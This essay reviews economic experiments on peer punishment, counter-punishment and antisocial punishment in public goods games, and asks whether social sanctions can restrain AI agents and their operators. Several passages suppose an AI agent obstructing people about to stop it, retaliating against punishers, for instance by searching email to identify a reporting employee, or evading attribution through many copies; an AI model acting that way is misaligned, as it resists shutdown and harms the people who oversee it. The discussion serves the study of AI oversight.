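# Can social sanctions restrain powerful AI agents and their operators? Evidence from punishment experiments

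## How economists study punishment, and why it matters for AI

Groups enforce shared rules partly by punishing members who break them, and the punishment need not come from a court. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The economists Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite the episode as a real-life parallel to the behavior they studied in the laboratory. A social sanction, in this sense, is a penalty that members of a group or society impose on someone for breaking a shared rule.

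Sanctions of this kind depend on the other members being able to hurt the one they punish, so they may not restrain a member who is too strong. This matters for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with limited supervision. It matters equally for their operators, the companies or people that run them and are legally responsible for them. For more than 25 years, economists have run experiments to measure when punishment restrains people and when it fails. The results give a fairly concrete picture of what a sanction needs to work.

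A sanction can affect its target in three ways. It can deter an actor who expects to be punished. It can disable the actor, as prison stops a burglar from burgling houses whether or not the threat of prison deters him. Or it can change what the actor wants, as when an offender comes to see the act as wrong. Shutting down an AI model or revoking its access to accounts and tools disables it. For an AI model, the counterpart of changing what an actor wants is retraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it no longer tends towards the act.

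Retraining is easy to confuse with deterrence, because developers often train models with penalties. When a developer gives unwanted behaviour low scores and adjusts the model's parameters to make that behaviour rarer, the model does not need to foresee the low score or mind it. Deterrence works only if the agent knows the rule, expects to be caught breaking it, values what it stands to lose and plans accordingly. Deterrence also leaves the agent's abilities and aims unchanged, so the good behaviour may last only as long as the threat does. People have little need to deter a system they can retrain or switch off, so deterrence matters most where they can do neither. The economists' experiments mainly measure deterrence.

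### The public goods game

The standard instrument is the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains most if all contribute. Four players each receive 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put nothing in. A player's earnings for the round are therefore:

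earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four)

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group receives 1.6 in total. If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps the original 20.

Now suppose that three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps all 20 of her tokens. The project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors earn 24 each, while the fourth player earns 44, the 24 from the project plus the 20 she kept. She is a free rider, a player who contributes little or nothing and shares in what others contribute. She earns 12 tokens more than the 32 she would have earned by contributing everything, and each of the others earns 8 less.

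A second stage adds peer punishment, in which group members punish each other at their own expense, with no authority involved. Players see what each of the others contributed and may then spend tokens to reduce someone's earnings. The number of tokens the target loses for each token the punisher spends is called the punishing power. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the same numbers as above and set the punishing power at three.

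At a punishing power of three, four tokens of punishment remove exactly the 12 tokens that the free rider gained, so the other three must spend more than four between them to make free riding a losing choice. If they spend five, the free rider ends with 29, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing. She still finishes ahead of her punishers, who now average fewer than 24 tokens each, but deterrence depends on whether contributing would have left her better off.

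### Why a selfish player would never punish

A player who cares only about her own earnings will not spend five tokens, or even one, to punish a free rider. In the last round, by the time she can punish, the contributions are already in and no further round will follow. Each token she spent on punishment would lower her earnings by one token and bring nothing back, so no selfish player punishes then.

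The players can all work this out in advance. Nobody fears punishment in the last round, so nobody contributes in it. Since everyone will contribute nothing in round ten regardless, punishing someone in round nine cannot improve behaviour in round ten, so nobody punishes in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies all the way back to the first round, so the prediction is no contributions and no punishment in any round. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, point out that the prediction stays the same however large the punishing power. Even a threat to take away 400 tokens has no effect if the players know that no one will carry it out.

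The selfish players lack a credible sanction, which is a threatened punishment that the punisher would still find worth carrying out after someone has broken the rule. This argument relies on the strong assumptions that all players are selfish and rational, know this about one another, and know which round is the last. If the game is open-ended or players can build reputations, a selfish player can have good reasons to punish.

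### What people did

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to remove those good reasons. In early 1996 they brought 112 students, from many fields but not economics, to a laboratory at the University of Zurich. The students played in groups of four with the payoffs given above. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew these lengths in advance. Some played as "partners", in a group that stayed together. Others played as "strangers", with the computer sorting 24 people into new groups every round. Nobody learned who had punished them, and even partners could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the other players' contributions in a new random order each round.

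The punishment differed slightly from the three-to-one version. Each punishment point took 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round, and points became more expensive as one punisher assigned more of them. One point cost one token, three cost four, and ten cost 30. Against a free rider with 44 tokens, the first token spent removed 4.4, while a single punisher who took all 44 removed only about 1.5 per token spent.

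The students contributed far more when they could punish one another.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the partners contributed everything they had, whereas 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Strangers also punished, although they were very unlikely to benefit from the target's later good behaviour. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), the longer working-paper version of the study, adds two sessions that removed even that small chance because no two players met more than once. Contributions in those sessions did not differ significantly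 from those of ordinary strangers.

Players mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. A player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of that round's earnings, while players who contributed more than the average received few. When the group punished a player for contributing less than their full endowment, that player contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

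Punishment could not have produced that response by taking away anyone's ability to free ride, because every player began each round with 20 new tokens. A free rider who lost most of her earnings in round three was just as able to free ride in round four. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a paper on the evolution of punishment, distinguishes punishment that weakens free riders relative to punishers from punishment that gets them to cooperate, and the Zurich game isolates the second kind.

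Some of the effect came from the expectation of punishment alone. In the sessions where the punishment condition came second, contributions jumped in its first round, before anyone had used the new option. But these players had just been through ten rounds of declining cooperation. Nikiforakis and Normann gave each player only one version of the game, and first-round contributions did not differ significantly between groups with and without punishment. The gap appeared from the second round. It seems that new players need to see some punishment before the threat affects them, and Fehr and Gächter themselves concluded that actual punishments were needed to make the threat fully credible.

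In the first round, groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it, because players paid to punish and lost earnings when punished, while contributions were still modest. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round onward, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In the final round, earnings with punishment were higher by roughly 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

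### How hard a punishment has to hit

If a sanction must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, punishing power should matter a great deal. Nikiforakis and Normann tested this at Royal Holloway, University of London, with 120 participants. They varied only the number of tokens that each token of punishment removed, and kept the rest of the game fixed, with the same 20 tokens and the same return of 0.4. The second column of the table is calculated from the lone free rider example above, and the last two columns show the experiment's results.

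| Punishing power | Tokens the group must spend to outweigh a gain of 12 | Contributions over ten rounds | Cumulative earnings, against groups without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 12 | fell | behind throughout |
| 2 | more than 6 | roughly level | ahead only in the last two rounds |
| 3 | more than 4 | rose | ahead from round seven |
| 4 | more than 3 | rose | ahead from round four |

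At a power of one, the option to punish did not stop the slide towards free riding, and the groups would have been richer without it. At a power of four, 75 per cent of choices in the last two rounds were full contributions, against 2 per cent in groups that could not punish. Only six groups played each version, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but average contributions rose with every step in punishing power.

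Strong punishment does not, however, reliably leave a group better off. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and ran the game under 360 conditions, varying 14 features at once, including group size, number of rounds, the return on contributions, and the cost and power of punishment. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But it lowered a measure of group earnings by 11 per cent in the first wave of experiments and by 5.5 per cent in a second wave designed to check the results, though the second fall was of borderline statistical significance.

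Results varied widely around those averages. In the second wave, which repeated each setting 8 to 12 times, punishment cut the earnings measure by 44 per cent in the worst setting and raised it by 29 per cent in the best. The best predictor of the outcome was whether players could talk to one another. Features also interacted. For example, how much a longer game improved punishment's effect on earnings depended on whether the group could communicate. The Zurich result is real but specific to a particular kind of setting, so applying it to a new one requires checking what has changed.

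### Who pays for the punishment

In the earlier example of the free rider with 44 tokens, one contributor might do all the punishing. She spends five tokens and ends the round with 19, while the other two contributors keep their 24. If the free rider then starts contributing, all four players earn 32 in the next round. Over the two rounds, the punisher earns 51 tokens and the other two contributors earn 56 each, because they benefit equally from the free rider's change without paying for the punishment.

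This is second-order free riding, which means leaving the burden of punishing to others while enjoying the cooperation it produces. The temptation arises because punishment is itself a public good. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes what happens over evolutionary time. Cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually replace them, until too few punishers remain to deter ordinary free riders, who then return. A group might also punish cooperators who do not punish, but someone would have to volunteer to bear that burden too.

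In the laboratory, participants pay a token or so to punish someone, which represents the much greater burdens of punishing someone in real life. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) lists these as time, energy, the risk of injury and retaliation, and the loss of relationships with the target or with onlookers. People have more reason to wait for someone else to act first when the target is more dangerous.

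Rewards would avoid some of this hostility, but a group that rewards cooperation must pay every cooperator, whereas a threat that everyone heeds costs almost nothing to maintain. Oliver's *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) argues on theoretical grounds that punishments suit cases where a group needs everyone to cooperate, and rewards suit cases where a few cooperators are enough. Oliver adds that groups often punish unevenly and in cycles, and that the resentment can disrupt the cooperation that the punishment enforces.

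Fehr and Gächter attributed so many people's willingness to pay to punish in Zurich to anger. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 francs to a project while the others gave between 14 and 18. On a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance, the median answer was 6. Anger makes a threat of punishment credible because an angry person will pay to punish even when there is nothing left to gain, which a purely calculating person would not do. Because the encounters were imagined, the answers are stronger evidence that free riding provokes anger than that anger drives punishment. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026) still describes the question of why people punish as hotly contested.

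Social norms may also encourage people to punish, by exposing those who don't to sanctions themselves. Mathew (2017) presented short fictional cases to Turkana people in Kenya, among whom informal punishment by peers sustains participation in dangerous warfare against other groups. Respondents wanted sanctions against people who left the punishing to others and against people who punished irresponsibly.

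### Four ways of being beyond punishment

In all the experiments so far, any player could hurt any other. An actor can escape that condition in at least four ways, only some of which depend on strength in the everyday sense.

An AI agent that is punished may lose nothing it values. Deductions deterred the students because their tokens were exchanged for francs at the end of the session. A player with no use for francs would have ignored the deductions, however many people imposed them. It is an open question what, if anything, an AI agent values as the students valued francs. An agent may hold a budget without caring whether it shrinks, unless it needs the money for its task.

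The target of a punishment may also be able to retaliate. The students in Zurich could not single out their punishers for revenge because they never learned who had punished them. Outside the laboratory, the target often knows, so a potential punisher has to consider the risk of retaliation.

Social sanctions can also fail when nobody can tell who did the harm. In the Zurich rounds without punishment, players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could tell that someone had free ridden but not who. A punishment stage would have been of little use to them with only that information. An agent that works through many accounts, or runs as one of many identical copies, could leave its victims in the same position.

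Finally, punishing the actor may do more harm than its offence. The lone free rider in the worked example took 8 tokens from each of the other three, 24 in total. At a punishing power of one half, the three would have to spend more than 24 tokens to outweigh her gain of 12. If the power is below 1.5, a member who tries to do this alone has to spend more than the 8 tokens she lost. The group might still pay to prevent later offences, but each further offence it has to punish makes this a worse bargain. Dependence on the actor can also make punishment more harmful than the offence. If a hospital schedules its operations through an AI agent, switching the agent off over a minor breach may harm the patients more than the breach did.

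The results of all four tests depend on whom the sanction targets. An operator can usually be identified, and it has money and managers who want to stay out of court, so a fine takes something it values. It may still be able to retaliate with lawsuits, or have customers who cannot do without it. An agent may have no money of its own and no fear of losing any, yet be easy to switch off. A society may therefore be able to punish one but not the other. A fine on the operator changes the agent's behaviour only if the operator can then retrain the agent, restrict it or shut it down. A penalty on the agent alone leaves the operator free to start another.

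## When the punished can hit back

Few people who confront a colleague, a neighbour or a company have the anonymity that protected punishers in Zurich. Their target may respond with counter-punishment, which means punishing someone for having punished. Anyone who imposes a sanction therefore also risks retaliation, and cannot know in advance how severe it will be.

### Adding a stage for revenge

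Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, let punished players retaliate. The participants were 84 students at Royal Holloway, who played ten rounds in groups of four with the usual 20 tokens and return of 0.4. The contribution and punishment stages followed the Zurich game. In a new third stage, everyone who had received punishment points learned who had sent them and could send points back at the same cost.

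Nikiforakis let only players who had received points act in the third stage, and only against the people who had sent them. Without that rule, a cautious player could have waited until the third stage to punish a free rider, when nobody could retaliate. The computer also gave every player a new number each round, so nobody could carry a grudge against a particular person into the next one. The target could hit back once and the exchange then ended, so the experiment allowed less revenge than many real disputes do.

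Sixty of the students played this game and a version with no punishment. The other 24 played the no-punishment version and a Zurich-style version with punishment but no revenge. As in Zurich, some played as partners and others as strangers.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment | Punishment and revenge | Punishment only (separate sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
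| Partners | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |

The 5.0 for strangers is the average of the three sessions (6.8, 2.5 and 5.8). The working paper gives an overall mean of 3.77, which does not match them. The last column also makes punishment look somewhat more effective than it was, because the students in those sessions were already more cooperative, contributing more than 6 tokens without punishment.

The trend over time is clearer than the averages. Partners who could take revenge contributed about 12 tokens at first and about 3.5 by the end. In the final round, 54 per cent of them contributed nothing, whereas most of the Zurich partners had contributed everything. Groups with punishment and revenge also earned less than they did without any punishment, in nine of the ten rounds among strangers and in six of the ten among partners. The gap closed towards the end, but only because players had largely stopped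 contributing and punishing. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), likewise reports that cooperation broke down and that groups earned less than groups without punishment.

### Fear of revenge and the waste it causes

Counter-punishment could do this damage in two ways. Cooperators who fear revenge may stop punishing, which lets free riders carry on. Or cooperators may keep punishing, and the group may waste its earnings on rounds of punishment and retaliation.

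Nikiforakis's results point mainly to fear of retaliation. Targets retaliated against only about a quarter of the 136 punishments among strangers and 30 per cent of the 91 among partners, although most who retaliated sent back at least as many points as they had received. Even so, players punished significantly less often than the Zurich students had, despite having far more free riding to punish. *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports that, in the published study, 89.6 per cent of players punished someone at least once when targets could not hit back, compared with 68.8 per cent when they could.

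The punishments that people did risk also had less effect. Only 30 per cent of partners contributed more after someone punished them, compared with 89 per cent in Zurich. Milder punishment cannot explain this, because the average punishment among partners was larger than in Zurich (2.2 points compared with 1.7). Even targets who did not take revenge mostly contributed as before. Nikiforakis suggests that they had noticed how reluctant the cooperators were to punish, and expected cooperation to fail whatever they did.

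In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13. None of the three punished much, and from round seven they cut their own contributions instead. In another group, one player spent most of his money assigning 77 punishment points over the game and still could not get the others to contribute more.

### Punishing people for how they punish

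The lone punisher with the 77 points got no help from the rest of his group, and the rules didn't let him punish them for staying out. Economists use the term higher-order punishment for punishing players over how they used, or failed to use, an earlier chance to punish. In principle it could offset the fear of revenge, because players who stayed out of the conflict would risk punishment too.

*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) measured the two forces separately. Its 120 participants at the University of Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with new labels each round. In most versions players could punish a second time, and these versions differed in the information players had when they did so.

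| What players knew when they could punish again | What this made possible | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No second chance to punish | Neither | 15.5 |
| Who had punished the others, but not who had punished them | Punishing non-punishers | 16.2 |
| Who had punished them, but not who had punished the others | Revenge | 7.2 |
| Who had punished whom | Both | 10.6 |
| Who had punished whom, with five punishment stages | Both, repeatedly | 9.9 |

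The possibility of revenge alone cut contributions by more than half. Players in groups where revenge was possible earned an average of 19.94 tokens per round, almost exactly the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Fear of revenge again seems to explain much of this. In the first punishment stage, these players assigned about half as many points as players in the one-stage game (0.73 per round against 1.51), although there was much more free riding to punish. Players who suffered revenge in one round also punished less in the next.

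Players punished those who had failed to punish, and those they targeted punished more in the next round. But this raised average contributions by less than one token when revenge was impossible and by about three tokens when it was possible. Neither increase was statistically significant, with only six groups playing each version. In this experiment, the pressure on bystanders was too weak to cancel the effect of revenge.

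Waste mattered much more with five punishment stages. Players assigned 4.1 punishment points per round, nearly three times as many as in the one-stage game. Average earnings were negative in the early rounds and stayed below 20 throughout.

Losses mounted quickly in one exchange. A player who had contributed 12 tokens assigned five punishment points to a player who had contributed nothing. The free rider sent one point back, the contributor sent three more, the free rider replied with two, and the contributor finished with another two. Before the exchange, the free rider had 32.8 tokens and the contributor had 20.8. Under the payoff rules, which followed those in Zurich, both ended the round slightly below zero, not counting anything the other two players did. Punishment also rose again in the final stage, when nobody could retaliate. Denant-Boemont and colleagues think some players had been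 holding back until it was safe to punish.

### Feuds over a long game

Groups might learn to avoid such exchanges given more time. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested 120 students in Melbourne over 30 rounds. Each point spent on punishment took three points from its target. In the unrestricted version, players could keep punishing within a round until nobody wanted to continue or nobody could. They also kept the same ID number for the whole game, so they could carry a grudge from one round to the next. Ten groups played this version, ten played with a single anonymous punishment stage, and ten played without punishment.

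| | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Unrestricted punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Earnings per round, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |
| Punishment points, rounds 1–15 | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Punishment points, rounds 16–30 | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Cooperation did not collapse here, so letting targets hit back does not inevitably cause the breakdown that Nikiforakis had found earlier. But the unrestricted groups did not get the usual earnings gain from cooperating. In the anonymous groups, players needed to punish less as contributions rose, and in the second half they earned 5 tokens per round more than groups without punishment. In the unrestricted groups, punishment stayed common, and players earned only slightly more than groups without punishment, a difference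 that was not statistically significant.

Two of the ten unrestricted groups did most of the damage, in feuds that ran over many rounds. Groups varied so much that the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was not statistically significant either. I read the result as a risk of occasional ruinous conflict rather than a loss that every group should expect.

### What talking changes

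The players in all these games were silent. Outside the laboratory, people usually explain why they are punishing someone, and a target who knows why may be less inclined to hit back. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* with 192 students in Valencia. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, kept the same player numbers throughout, and could punish and counter-punish only in the middle ten rounds.

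In some groups, players could attach a message to their punishment, saying how much everyone should contribute and choosing one of three reasons. In others, anyone who counter-punished had to write something to the target. A third set had both kinds of message, and a fourth had neither.

Without messages, players contributed 10.0 tokens on average in the middle rounds. They contributed 15.0 with the message about what to give, 15.4 when counter-punishers had to write a message, and 14.1 with both. Earnings were also higher with messages once the groups had settled down. The increase from 10.0 to 15.0 may be partly luck, because the groups with the message about what to give were already contributing more in the opening ten rounds, before the rules differed. This was not true of the groups in which counter-punishers had to write.

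It is less clear why the messages worked. The amount of first-stage punishment did not differ between the versions, and the evidence for less counter-punishment depends on which other factors the analysis controls for. Players who had to write when they counter-punished often used the space to say how much people should contribute. Of those who chose a reason from the list, just over 70 per cent picked the one about everybody being better off, and a tenth or fewer threatened consequences. The groups seem to have benefited from agreeing on a standard, at whichever stage they did so.

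Andrighetto and colleagues also compared their silent groups with groups from an earlier study that had no counter-punishment stage, and found almost the same contributions (10.0 and 10.7). Revenge may still be harmful, because players in both studies kept the same player numbers from round to round, so a target could always retaliate in the next round's punishment stage.

### Why people hit back

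Punishing fairly may not protect a punisher from retaliation. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, a study of 336 students at the University of York, Kamei and Tabero (2025) found that players who had punished below-average contributors lost an average of 1.9 tokens to counter-punishment, while those who had punished anyone else lost 2.6. The difference was not statistically significant.

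Some of the students made their decisions in teams of three, after a minute of online chat. Deciding as a team changed little. Whether students decided alone or in teams, punishment with counter-punishment did not raise average contributions significantly above the level without either. Kamei and Tabero had two coders independently classify the reasons teams gave in the chat logs. Of the reasons on which the coders agreed well enough to use, only an emotional one, such as a team's anger at the team that had punished it, significantly predicted counter-punishment.

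The anger that makes punishment credible therefore also makes free riders willing to retaliate, even at a loss to themselves. In another experiment, Hopfensitz and Reuben (2007) found that guilt made punished players less inclined to retaliate and more cooperative. They concluded that punishment deters effectively only when such emotions are present.

Punishing an AI agent could be risky even if it feels neither anger nor guilt. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to obstruct people who are about to stop it, whether or not it resents them, and without guilt it would lack one of the things that keep people from retaliating. Potential punishers would respond to the losses they expected, whatever the agent's motives.

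### Confronting strangers in the Athens subway

In a laboratory, people who face revenge can lose no more than their earnings from the session. To see what people do when the risks are real, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had assistants break rules in front of passengers at the main subway station in Athens. In 150 cases the assistant blocked the left side of an escalator, where people expect to walk. In another 150 the assistant dropped litter in front of a single passenger.

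Passengers enforced the rule in 35 of the 300 cases (11.7 per cent), of which 29 involved blocking the escalator and only six involved littering. Yet in a separate survey of 150 passengers, 91 per cent said that littering would bother them, compared with 45 per cent for blocking the escalator. Among those who would be bothered but would not confront the offender, 61 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason (72 per cent for littering and 45 per cent for the escalator).

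Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that people see someone who litters as knowingly defying everybody else, and so as more likely to retaliate if criticized than someone blocking an escalator, who may not know the custom. If they are right, people may be least willing to confront the offenders who most need punishing.

The evidence for fear comes from what people said in a survey, and one result from the station fits that explanation less well. Passengers confronted a man 1.90 metres tall in 10 cases out of 100, about as often as a man 1.70 metres tall, whom they confronted in 12 out of 100. The researchers suggest that even the shorter man may have seemed threatening enough to deter people, but perhaps some passengers gave fear as a respectable excuse for not bothering.

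### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

The low rate in Athens is relevant to a wider objection to punishment experiments. Francesco Guala reviewed the anthropological literature and found no evidence that small societies without leaders use costly material punishment, except to regulate sexual conflict. He suggested that such punishment looks common in the laboratory because most experiments leave out things that limit it in daily life, including counter-punishment and the chance to talk to the offender.

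Balafoutas and Nikiforakis reply that the anthropological cases cannot settle whether people are willing to punish, because members of small societies meet repeatedly and have other ways of enforcing their rules. The economist Marco Casari points out that they can withhold rewards. In a later field study that allowed both methods, people seemed to prefer withholding a reward to direct punishment. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, Nikiforakis attributes this to the risk of retaliation. Mathew described how the Turkana informally punish men who shirk in warfare, which also looks like an exception to Guala's generalisation.

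Another possible reply is that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. In Melbourne, the groups with anonymous punishment used it less as contributions rose, so an observer who arrived late would have seen little of it. But this cannot explain the findings in Athens, where the researchers counted responses to violations that had just happened.

The Athens study does show that some people will confront a stranger even when they have nothing obvious to gain. Most of the 23 escalator enforcers interviewed said they objected to the breach itself, and only five gave being in a hurry as their sole reason. In laboratory games in the same city, 88.6 per cent of participants punished someone. That figure covers a whole session with many opportunities to punish, while each subway passenger had only one, so the gap between the laboratory and the subway is smaller than it looks. Even so, Guala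 seems to be right that experiments with anonymous punishers are a poor guide to how often people will punish someone face to face.

### Protection for those who punish

Peer punishment in these experiments worked best when targets could not single out their punishers for revenge. In Rennes, groups contributed more than 15 tokens on average in both versions of the experiment that hid the punisher's identity from the target, and fewer than 11 in all three that revealed it. Denant-Boemont and colleagues conclude that limiting opportunities for revenge leaves groups better off.

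Punishers who cannot stay anonymous may need backing from others. Nikiforakis concluded that people often need a formal, independent body to enforce cooperation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the harm feuds cause helps explain why groups give the power to punish to the police or a head of department. Neither experiment included such an authority. The evidence on informal backing is mixed. Pressure on bystanders had no significant effect in Rennes, but a shared standard raised contributions by about half in Valencia.

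It may be especially hard to stay anonymous when punishing an AI agent. An employee who reports an agent's misconduct has little anonymity if the agent can search the company's email and access logs, and a customer who sues the operator usually has to give their name.

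## When cooperators are punished

Anonymity protects punishers whatever their reasons. A free rider can anonymously take tokens from someone who contributed more than she did. Economists call punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher antisocial punishment. In some places it is common enough to cancel the benefits of punishment.

### One game in 16 cities

Most of the early evidence that punishment sustains cooperation came from the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each point a player spent on punishment took three points from the target, and punishers stayed anonymous. The students were similar in age, mostly middle class and usually strangers to one another, which made the cities easier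 to compare.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
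| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. It also nearly doubled the gap between the most and least cooperative cities, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. Students' contributions without punishment poorly predicted their contributions with it. Melbourne had the lowest average without punishment but the largest increase once it was introduced. Muscat's average was twice as high to begin with and did not rise.

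Students in every city punished free riders, and by fairly similar amounts. Antisocial punishment, which targets people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied far more. It was rare in Boston, but in some other cities players punished these people as harshly as those who had contributed less. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed.

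### How it undoes the threat

A threat of punishment works only if cooperating offers some safety from it. In the earlier example, the others spent five tokens punishing the lone free rider, which left her with 29, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing everything. Now suppose that someone would have spent two tokens punishing her even if she had contributed everything. Contributing would then have left her with 26, so she would have done better by free riding, even though the group punishes free riders as hard as before.

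The students' reactions fit this account. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its low contributors raised their contributions after being punished (a correlation of −0.87). But in 12 of the 16 cities, cooperators who were punished did not contribute less afterwards, as Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of research on antisocial punishment. These cooperators may have assumed that another cooperator had punished them and that they deserved it. The harm therefore seems to come more from free riders who see no reason to contribute more than from cooperators who give up.

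Low cooperation may also encourage antisocial punishment. Cities where students contributed little in the first round, before they had experienced any punishment, later spent more on punishing cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues therefore controlled for each group's first-round contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower in the remaining rounds, or 1.3 tokens lower when they compared groups within the same city. The link is therefore not just a difference between countries, but the comparison cannot prove which causes which.

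A minority of players punish cooperators. *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2020) sorted the same students statistically by how they punished. About 52 per cent punished only free riders, 30 per cent punished both free riders and cooperators, and 18 per cent never punished. In the 2019 working-paper version, which used a slightly different sorting, more than half of the students in Muscat and Riyadh punished both, compared with less than a fifth in Nottingham and Copenhagen. Groups with four players who punished both earned an average of 15.0 tokens per round, less than the 20 they would have had by doing nothing. Groups with no such players earned 25.5. Part of that gap is automatic, because the sorting relied on the same punishments that lowered the earnings.

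The label "antisocial" also covers some mild cases. A player who contributes 3 tokens and punishes someone who contributed 5 counts as an antisocial punisher, although both are mostly free riding. Andrews (2025), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data by looking only at how much the target had contributed. Higher contributors received less punishment in every city except Riyadh and Muscat, where contributions made no significant difference. Students in Athens were therefore punished less when they contributed more, but evidently the reduction was too small to change their behaviour.

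### Why punish a cooperator?

Revenge is an obvious motive for punishing cooperators. A punished free rider does not know who took his tokens, but can guess that it was a cooperator. Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished cooperators more after receiving punishment in the previous round. The relationship was strong in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. Because of this blind counter-punishment, hiding a punisher's identity only partly protects her, since the target may take revenge on cooperators in general.

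But revenge cannot explain all punishment of cooperators. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment in which Swiss and Russian participants played one-shot games, so they had no earlier punishment to avenge. The Russians still punished cooperators more than the Swiss did.

Some players may punish cooperators simply to finish ahead of them. When each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. If this is the motive, antisocial punishment should stop when it no longer gives the punisher an advantage, but the evidence is mixed. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared when each token spent removed only one. In an experiment with Dutch speakers, it fell from 28 per cent of all punishments at the usual price to 13 per cent when punishers had to spend three tokens to remove one. Punishing at that price puts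 players further behind, so those who still did it must have wanted something else or misunderstood the game.

Sylwester and colleagues nevertheless argue that competition for status is the main cause. They cite an experiment in which players could express disapproval of one another but not reduce anyone's earnings. Players directed this disapproval at free riders and stopped targeting cooperators. This suggests that people who punish cooperators want to make them poorer and have little interest in expressing disapproval.

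A generous person can also make everyone else look bad. In one American experiment, participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of their group and those who gave a lot and took little. *Why Hate the Good Guy?* tested whether such resentment is partly strategic, and reports that participants punished cooperators more when competing to be chosen as a partner for a later game. A player who cannot match a rival's generosity may use punishment to discourage it.

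People may instead punish whatever is unusual. Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* reports a laboratory experiment in which norms about what people typically do led participants to punish unusually generous group members. The norms had no such effect on the punishment of free riders.

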